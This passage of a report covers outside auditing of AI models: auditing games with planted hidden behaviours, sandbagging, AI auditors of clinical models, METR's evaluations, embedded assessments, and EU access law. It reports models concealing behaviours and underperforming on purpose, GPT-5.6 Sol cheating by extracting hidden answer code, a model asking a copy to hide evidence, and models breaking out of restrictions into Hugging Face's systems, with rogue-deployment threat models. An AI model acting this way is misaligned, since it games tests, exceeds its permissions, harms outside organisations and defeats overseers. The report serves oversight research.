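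Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 models to test it on. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been trained not to admit it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

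With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all black-box, and each used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. The best removed the chat format and had the model continue raw text, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply (53.2%), and the third supplied the first words of the model's answer (51.6%).

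Tools that read or changed activations helped less. On models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents and had the weakest training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. The agent sometimes had the right evidence but failed to use it. In one case, a tool showed that the model was processing something about the format of programming competitions, a clue that it cheated on coding tests, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable model might have used the clue better.

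A commercial API may not offer the three tools used to get these results. Anthropic's newer models no longer let customers write the start of the answer, and standard chat APIs generally add the chat format themselves, which rules out the other two tools. An auditor of a closed model may therefore need special permission to use the tools, even though all three need only text in and text out. The model's owner could provide them by building three more endpoints, without exposing any activations.

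### When asking the model is enough

Black-box tools may also do well in these tests because the planted behaviours are easy to elicit by prompting. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested an AI auditor on models with planted medical biases. The more often a model showed its bias, the more often the auditor found it by prompting (correlation 0.79). Access to a model's internals would presumably be more valuable if the model showed its bias less often.

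Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pando* by varying how they trained models to explain their own decisions. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as approving a request only if logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70. Some models were also trained to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some were not trained to explain it. An AI auditor saw ten decisions by each model and then had to predict its other decisions. The table gives the auditor's average accuracy with only the ten decisions, with the model's explanation as well, and with a gradient-based measure of which facts influenced each decision instead of the explanation.

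| Model's training | Ten decisions only | With the model's explanation | With gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| True explanations | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| False explanations | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |
| No explanations | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

If a model explains its decisions accurately, an auditor can learn the reasons by asking. Gradients are more useful when the explanation is false or missing. The auditor doesn't know in advance whether an explanation is accurate, so it makes sense to compare it with the gradients. If the model's stated reason is risk but the gradients point to the user's nationality, she knows to investigate the role of nationality next.

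Other tools for reading the models' internals added almost nothing. Zhong and colleagues found that these tools mostly detected which facts were in the input rather than which ones affected the decision. Gradients helped less as the auditor saw more example decisions, so queries could partly replace access to gradients, as in the fairness task. With three decisions instead of ten, gradients improved accuracy by about ten percentage points for models without truthful explanations.

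### Faults that nobody planted

Faults that researchers plant in a model may be unusually easy to see in its activations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour that had arisen by itself. In one example, Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing a function that picks a random number. For the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually said 2 to 9. The inputs were named "max" and "min". Gemma made the error in 26 of 30 replies with those names, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the original names had evidently misled it.

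The researchers collected many such cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Three tools for reading activations that had helped in earlier auditing games gave the agent no advantage over reading the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk stands out because it activates a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural mistake is usually already in the prompt, and the tools rarely show which part of the prompt led to which part of the answer.

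An auditor can investigate such mistakes through an ordinary text endpoint by editing the prompt and sampling again. A full investigation by an AI agent cost one to two dollars. But the study covers only behaviour that researchers can explain by editing prompts. If an auditor suspects that a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so, she may not find an edit that shows whether she is right. The study's tools could also only read activations, so it did not test activation patching.

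### Hidden abilities

Fine-tuning can help when a model deliberately does badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team trained some models to underperform on certain tests, and a second team tried to identify them. The second team misjudged most of the models.

Prompting failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated a weaker model. Probes did better, but they also reacted to harmless quirks, such as using double negatives, that the first team had added as decoys. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved honest models too, so a jump in the score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. An auditor who mainly wants to know what the model can do still finds out either way.

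An owner could offer this test through a fixed fine-tuning endpoint. The auditor would have to choose the training examples herself, since fine-tuning on questions from other tests didn't work. Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained to underperform may be easier to restore than models that developed the behavior on their own.

### An AI auditor that writes its own code

In two studies from November 2026, an AI auditor had more freedom to compute but no more access to the model it was auditing. Both studies tested GPT-6 Astra as the auditor of models that predict patient outcomes. Hospitals often receive such models without the data used to build them, and a commercial model may return only predictions.

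In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks with 105 to 38,401 weights on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They planted an artificial relationship in some of them, such as a risk of death that rises once a laboratory value passes a threshold. Astra had to explain what each network computed. In some runs it had the weights in its prompt and no tools. In others it could write and run code in a tool that held a prediction function, with or without the weights.

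Without tools, Astra did well on networks with 353 weights but became unreliable at 3,457. With the tool, it recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs on networks that had one, and it had no false positives in the 21 runs on networks without one. It was as accurate with the prediction function alone as with the weights.

Astra also audited a network whose training data left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families take dying patients home. The network therefore underestimated these women's risk. With the tool, Astra identified the group in all six runs, three with the weights and three without. An ordinary search program found nearly the same group in under a second, with the age cutoff at 70 rather than 65. However, the researchers wrote that program knowing what kind of fault to expect.

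In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) then trained eight models on real records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. They made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw, such as a symptom that lowered the predicted risk when it should have raised it. Astra could run code that queried the models but couldn't see inside them. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and a run typically took 16 minutes.

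Astra also wrote a formula to imitate each model. Liu and Yang scored the formulas by R², which is 1 if a formula reproduces all the variation in the model's predictions. They repeated the test on two of the networks with the weights available. The average R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them.

The auditor's main weakness was that it reported too many problems. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of these were real effects too small to count, but about 15% of the 1,089 described something the program couldn't find in the model. Astra also reported problems in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw. A company would rightly object if an auditor published such a list unchecked. But the auditor can check each item with further queries, and when Astra found the planted flaw, it almost always listed it first.

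### Why code could replace the weights

One run of Astra's code could query a network about an array of invented patients. A network with 20 inputs has only 190 pairs of inputs, so a program can test every pair for an interaction. Once the program has mapped how the predictions respond, seeing the weights adds little. Liu and Yang mention a study of radiotherapy networks in which an auditor without tools did worse with a limited number of queries than with the weights. They suggest that performance depends on how much the auditor can compute and query, not on access to the weights.

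This reasoning doesn't carry over easily to a chatbot. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and changing one word can change the whole reply. No program can map that many prompts, so a backdoor can stay hidden from an auditor who makes any realistic number of queries. But for small prediction models, the results suggest that regulators could require vendors to provide a prediction function and allow plenty of queries, rather than hand over the model's weights.

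Astra's tool was a small example of flexible query access. In the stroke study, it blocked attempts to load other software or open files, stopped each run after 60 seconds and returned at most 20,000 characters. Of 1,219 requests, it refused 15 for breaking rules about names or libraries, and nobody had to approve the rest. The researchers call the tool a guard and not a security boundary, so a company would need much stronger protection for valuable weights or private records.

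An auditor doesn't need such a tool if the vendor already sells predictions through an API, as long as she can afford enough queries and her contract doesn't forbid systematic testing.

### Questions that gain from flexible access

Flexible access helps most when the researcher can't say in advance what she needs to compute. An endpoint can supply the data for measuring a fairness gap, because the calculation is known from the start. But a researcher who suspects a hidden objective may read activations, notice an odd concept, write prompts about it and then change the activations to see whether the behaviour disappears. The owner could build an endpoint for each step, but the researcher could still run only the versions the owner had thought of. Detecting new kinds of lie poses the same problem, since a probe that works on one kind may fail on another.

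Flexible access is most clearly needed for usage logs. None of these experiments involved one, so they don't show how many more problems auditors would find in a log by running their own code than by using fixed endpoints.

The experiments have other limits:

- **Small or open models.** The classifiers in the fairness task had five inputs, and the largest language model in the lie-detection test had 72 billion weights. The best closed models may hide their behaviour better, or explain it better.
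- **Planted flaws.** Fine-tuning a model to have one quirk tends to leave clear traces in its activations. Flaws that emerge during ordinary training may be more diffuse, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge.
- **Few tasks and few auditors.** Goyal and colleagues say their curves don't represent all audits. Most of the other studies relied on one or two AI agents, whose difficulties with a tool may not be those of a human expert.

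Outsiders can't repeat the work of Goyal and colleagues on a closed model, because comparing the levels of access requires having all of them. The model's owner could repeat it by planting several flaws in copies of the model, giving some outside teams a fixed API and others flexible query access, and publishing how many flaws each team found and how much staff time each type of access took.

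## The access outside evaluators were given in 2026

No AI company appears to have published such a comparison, but in 2026 several companies gave outside evaluators more than a text endpoint. Their access ranged from an API with a few extra models to a desk inside the company.

### An API with extra models

In mid-2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models, mostly through an API. METR could query the final version and a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked the usual safeguards. It could run any test that works by sending prompts, and it could read the raw reasoning that OpenAI hides from customers. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up its coding agent for tests and gave written answers to METR's questionnaire about risk.

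METR mainly tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task a model completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. This was hard because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated such cases.

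| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It instead used other test scores that OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI abilities, to conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

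OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught these. But it warned that a later model with fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them, and that nobody can rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems.

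METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. The two sides had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

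OpenAI had used similar terms for some time. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. Under one contract, anything an evaluator discovers by using an unreleased model is confidential if the model is still unreleased on the planned publication date. An evaluator who found such a model dangerous would need OpenAI's written permission to publish the finding.

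### Questions about four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The answer depends on how closely each company watches its agents, which nobody can learn by prompting a public model.

Each company let METR query its most capable internal model and read the raw reasoning, and gave METR non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16. METR concluded that the AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

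METR wrote a private report for each company, and that company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies received a draft of it as a courtesy one week before the planned publication date.

Any company could also leave the project without METR telling the public, until it approved the use of its information. Four companies stayed, but readers can't know whether a fifth took part and then left. METR also admits that it had a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and that maintaining good relationships with the companies influenced its judgement. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented under the report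 that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". Outsiders with ordinary API accounts have no such reason to hold back, and the election test described earlier openly ranked the chatbots.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

During internal testing in 2026, some of OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the models' behaviour in July and August.

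*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could not query the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Not being able to query the model seriously limits an inquiry like this. Records of what an agent did rarely show which part of its instructions or surroundings led it to act that way. To find that out, investigators need to change one detail, run the model again and see whether it still attacks, much as Karvonen and colleagues did with Gemma's programming error. OpenAI could have offered a form of flexible query access by running the investigators' altered versions of the scenario in a sealed copy of its test environment. On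 July 28 METR published an outline of the questions that outside investigations of such incidents should answer and the access they might require.

### Working inside the companies

The six days at OpenAI were an early embedded assessment, in which outside staff work inside the owner's systems. According to Charnock and colleagues, the first such assessment at a leading AI company took place in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

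In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face.

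OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Two of them published detailed terms: Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms from OpenAI and Apollo Research.

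| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people; Anthropic's chief executive has promised an ongoing arrangement | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risks from the company's models | Whether models covertly work against their developers' controls | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
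| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, and pre-approved employees | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Company's control over publication | Can require redactions in preset categories, and decides what belongs in them | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions of non-public information; bars results about internal-only models |

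Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will then report what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs. If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also receive the unredacted report.

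The rule about internal-only models could keep the most important findings from the public. OpenAI will give Transluce at least one such model, and if Transluce finds that the model deceives its developers, the committee will be told but the public won't. This is a real concern because the break-in at Hugging Face involved internal models.

Apollo Research faces a different limit on publishing what its staff hear in conversation. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a month, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

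The other two assessors at OpenAI have different roles. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the limits of that run and the agreed access, using saved versions of the model and records from training and monitoring. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

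### What had come out by December

By early December 2026, outsiders could judge the OpenAI pilot only by its terms, because Transluce was just due to start and Apollo Research's four-month period would end in mid-March 2027 at the earliest.

Outside evaluators had more information to work with at Anthropic. On November 5, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research there. It found a significant acceleration, which raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, telling METR that it did so to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

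METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers how much is missing, but doesn't let them check METR's reasoning. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. An independent expert might well have interpreted the same evidence differently.

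### The case for embedding, and its price

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late. The break-in at Hugging Face happened much earlier in development, so no test of the final version could have prevented it. A model may do its worst damage inside the company, long before release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. Testing is also made harder by evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument, since it was already taking steps to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper.

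Charnock and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, make a similar case and add that embedding evaluators can improve security. A company can control its secrets more tightly if evaluators use its machines in its building than if it sends material to them. Embedded evaluators can also follow up an unexpected finding without first negotiating new access.

Unlike a researcher with flexible query access, an embedded evaluator can ask one question after another without waiting for a review each time. The company mainly reviews the evaluators at the start and their report at the end. This makes embedded access much better for investigating a problem that nobody has clearly defined. It also exposes evaluators to a lot of confidential information, sometimes by accident.

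Companies have good reasons to worry about this. In 2026, METR reported that attackers had stolen a key it used to reach public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take offsite and preventing them from joining a competitor for a set period. They note that companies may also fear legal trouble or embarrassment if evaluators uncover wrongdoing. Confidentiality rules shouldn't protect a company from that kind of embarrassment, and Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control so that companies can't redact findings because they are unfavourable.

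The work also takes up employees' time. Charnock and colleagues propose standard contracts and a company liaison to reduce the burden, but they want assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. They also want the company to grant any request for information unless it gives the evaluator a specific reason for refusing. OpenAI's terms with Transluce instead let the company decide which requests to grant.

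### The dispute over OpenAI's pilot

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", and critics say the pilot falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. If an OpenAI employee who hasn't been pre-approved by the company contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators there have to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message one another.

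OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot as a voluntary step by OpenAI, but agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's and calls the pilot a first step towards a broader assessment in early 2027. The restrictions on conversation matter most because evaluators can request only documents they know about. An employee's passing remark or an old argument on Slack could reveal a problem nobody thought to include in the agreement. A company that chooses which employees may speak freely can keep evaluators away from the employees most likely to mention such a problem.

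An open letter of September 18 had already set a higher standard. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators must be independent and have full editorial control. They should have no other significant business with the company, and no payment may depend on their findings.
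2. Companies should host several organisations with different expertise and encourage them to share where their conclusions differ.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms. Redactions should be subject to a time limit, and should protect only critical interests such as security and privacy.
4. Companies must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that would survive such conclusions.
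5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

OpenAI's pilot meets some of these conditions, such as using several organisations, but not the fifth. OpenAI can also request redactions of "non-public information" from Transluce's report, which is a broader right than the letter would allow. The letter recommends making such conditions standard and enforceable, and gives the terms in the forum's AEF-1 standard as an example. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot, which should make them easier to compare with the terms of later assessments.

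### Turning access into evidence

Even full access doesn't guarantee a useful result. In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, evaluators could run the model and read its reasoning, but their estimates still ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, and more queries would not have settled whether cheating should count as success. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the same point and asks how to ensure that embedded evaluations produce something useful.

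One remedy is to agree beforehand on what the evidence should test. OpenAI proposed this in a September document, described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The document defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, along with its conditions and limits. For instance, a company might claim that its monitors catch at least 95% of attempts by coding agents to switch off logging. An evaluator could stage 200 attempts and count how many the monitors miss. If they missed 25, or 12.5%, the claim would almost certainly be false. Almost no result could disprove a vaguer claim, such as that the monitoring is "robust".

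Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. It warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. A company that lists its own claims may leave out its weakest points, so evaluators also need some time for their own questions.

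OpenAI's document also gives companies time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but the evaluators' report should describe both the original problem and the repair, because the company's safeguards did fail.

### A few insiders and many customers

The evaluators who have worked inside Anthropic or OpenAI, or have agreements to do so, come from a few organisations. Most other researchers still use the commercial API, sometimes with free credits, and there are far too many of them for any company to host.

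This division affects independence because companies choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator that loses a company's trust may lose access that is hard to replace. An outsider with an ordinary account can't look inside the company, but has much less to lose by criticising it. METR tests models from both OpenAI and Anthropic and works inside both companies, so much of what the public learns about their internal risks depends on one organisation's judgement and its relationships with them. Few groups could easily take its place. In August, METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, far more than most university teams could hope for.

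These evaluations are also hard to replicate. Other researchers can set similar software tasks for the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but they may find cheating harder to spot without the raw reasoning. They can't repeat METR's work at Anthropic at all. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, said in October that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare and that reproducing a test may require the model's weights. A company could get a second opinion without publishing anything by giving another organisation the same evidence and asking it to work separately. It could also preserve the evaluators' code and data, and let outsiders submit corrections or new analyses through flexible query access.

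The choice of evaluators also narrows the range of questions. The assessments described here deal mainly with what models can do and whether they might escape their developers' control. Both subjects are important, and Apollo Research is right that nobody can study them properly from outside. But none of the arrangements covers whether a chatbot refuses older users more often than younger ones, though researchers can study that through a text endpoint. The question about false statements is harder to study, because only an organisation such as Goodfire can examine the activations of OpenAI's closed models.

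Embedding helps least with questions about usage logs. Even the AI Evaluator Forum, which asks for evaluators to have the access of a senior employee, makes an exception for customers' sensitive data. An evaluator could therefore get everything the Forum asks for in its letter and still be unable to read the conversations that would show how often toxic answers reached users last month. Flexible query access suits this case better, since the researcher needs only the count. In the letter, the Forum also asks companies to treat embedded evaluators as a complement to wider access for independent researchers.

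Embedded evaluators could help provide that access. They could check that a research service's log is complete and that its endpoint runs the deployed model. They could also take part in release review, so the company isn't the only judge of which answers are safe to publish.

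## What the law says about the form of access

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves what their embedded evaluators could see. But under European Union law, regulators can demand access to general-purpose AI models, and researchers can ask a regulator to order large online platforms to share data. The United States has relied more on voluntary commitments.

### Article 92 of the AI Act

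Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, evaluate general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The Commission's AI Office can do this if a company's documents don't show whether it is complying with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, such as a model acting outside human control. Outside researchers can't demand access under this article and can take part only if the Commission appoints them as independent experts.

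The European Commission's official text of *Article 92* allows access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission specifies the form of access and the deadline for each evaluation. It can ask for access to an API, the source code, the weights or the infrastructure hosting the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It can also ask for every level of access that the company's employees have.

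These powers would presumably cover activation patching, so the Commission could investigate whether a model represents a statement as false while asserting it. The Commission can also set a minimum speed and volume of requests, so that a company can't slow an evaluation with rate limits. It can require the company to switch off any logging of the Commission's queries. This would help with the "mutual privacy problem" that Bucknall and colleagues describe, though the Commission would still need a way to check that the logging was off.

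The regulation doesn't mention usage logs, so a company could argue that access to a model and its infrastructure doesn't include users' stored conversations. The Commission has a separate power to demand information and could use it to ask how often toxic answers reached users last month, but the company would do the counting.

The Commission selects the experts who evaluate a company, either through an open call or from its scientific panel of 60 AI specialists, and the company can only submit reasoned objections. In judging an expert's independence, the Commission has to consider any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. METR's and Apollo Research's agreements with OpenAI would count against them, although the rule doesn't automatically exclude them. The Commission may therefore struggle to find experts who are both experienced and independent. Experts have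 to keep confidential information secret, and the regulation gives them no right to publish their findings.

If a company refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can then challenge the decision at the EU's Court of Justice. If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company broke the law, it can keep the model off the market in the meantime.

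### Requests for information, but no known evaluation

The Commission has had these powers since August 2, 2026, but by early December it did not appear to have used Article 92. It started with formal requests for information, which the AI Office first sent on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The AI Office also questioned OpenAI about the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story. The questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models.

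In November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk also describes an open letter that urged EU leaders to fully enforce the rules by following the information requests with evaluations and even fines. On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

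The EU has obtained some access by negotiation instead. In September its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the company had released only to a limited number of approved partners. ENISA already had access to OpenAI's latest models, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Negotiation can be quicker than a legal demand, but the company can refuse without being fined.

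The Commission's powers over unreleased models may be weaker. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the incidents have raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape a testing environment. If the Act doesn't cover them, the Commission might be unable to use Article 92 to examine the kind of model that attacked Hugging Face.

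Staffing also limits how many evaluations the AI Office can run. Its AI safety team had 38 people in July 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*). The implementing regulation already allows employee-level access for a particular evaluation, but a permanent presence would probably need new rules.

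### "Appropriate" access under the Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice deals with the evaluations that companies arrange themselves. Companies can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta hasn't signed, so it has to show compliance another way.

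Under the Code, signatories must give outside evaluators of the riskiest models "appropriate" access, information and time. A measure may be appropriate because it is "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" than the state of the art, but the Code doesn't list what evaluators should get under each standard. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each one.

| Level and standard | Access to the model | Information about it |
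|---|---|---|
| AL1: best practice | Replies and raw reasoning; copies saved during training; a version without safety training; the option to turn filters off | Hidden instructions; topics included in or left out of the training data; details of safeguards; statements about the company's own tests |
| AL2: state of the art | AL1, plus fine-tuning, word probabilities, a choice of sampling methods and the filters' responses | AL1, plus the settings used in the product and a detailed description of the company's test methods |
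| AL3: more innovative | AL2, plus full access to activations, gradients and filters, and fine-tuning with a custom measure of error | AL2, plus a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports |

Evaluators would get at least 20 business days at the first two levels and longer at the third. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025, outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

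Even AL1 offers more than an ordinary customer gets. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which included the raw reasoning and the "railfree" version, was close to AL1 in some respects. AL2 includes fine-tuning and word probabilities, which OpenAI has been phasing out or restricting for customers. To provide AL2, OpenAI would have to keep or rebuild those endpoints for evaluators.

A fixed API could provide most of AL1 and AL2. AL3 needs more flexibility, because a researcher who chooses her own measure of error normally has to write code for it. Charnock and colleagues also include "controlled querying of datasets", which is close to flexible query access, in their fullest level of disclosure about training data. They don't include users' conversations at any level.

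The levels are one interpretation of the Code, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that people can reasonably disagree about what it requires. For example, they point out that after a model's release, signatories must give the evaluators who monitor it access to its least restricted version and its raw reasoning. They infer that evaluators should also get both before release, because the security risks are similar. A company could reply that an unreleased model is a more valuable secret.

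The standards also depend partly on what companies already do. The Code defines best practice as what model providers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk, so the standard could stay low if they all gave evaluators little access. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues classed white-box access as beyond the state of the art because outside evaluators hadn't tried it on closed models. If Goodfire's work on the internals of OpenAI's models goes well, other companies may find it harder to call such access experimental, and the standard could rise.

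The Code calls for outside evaluation but leaves the form of access largely to the developer. The AI Office can later judge whether that access was appropriate. Evaluators can complain to the AI Office, but they can't compel a developer to give them more access.

More detailed guidance may follow. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It also plans a workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. The Commission's *Call for participants* lists questions about what access embedded evaluators should have, how to resolve disputes about the scope of their work, and on what grounds a company may redact their reports. OpenAI and its critics disagreed on these same issues in November.

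### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, outside researchers can request a company's private data to answer their own research questions. The article applies only to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks to the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or the company's efforts to reduce them.

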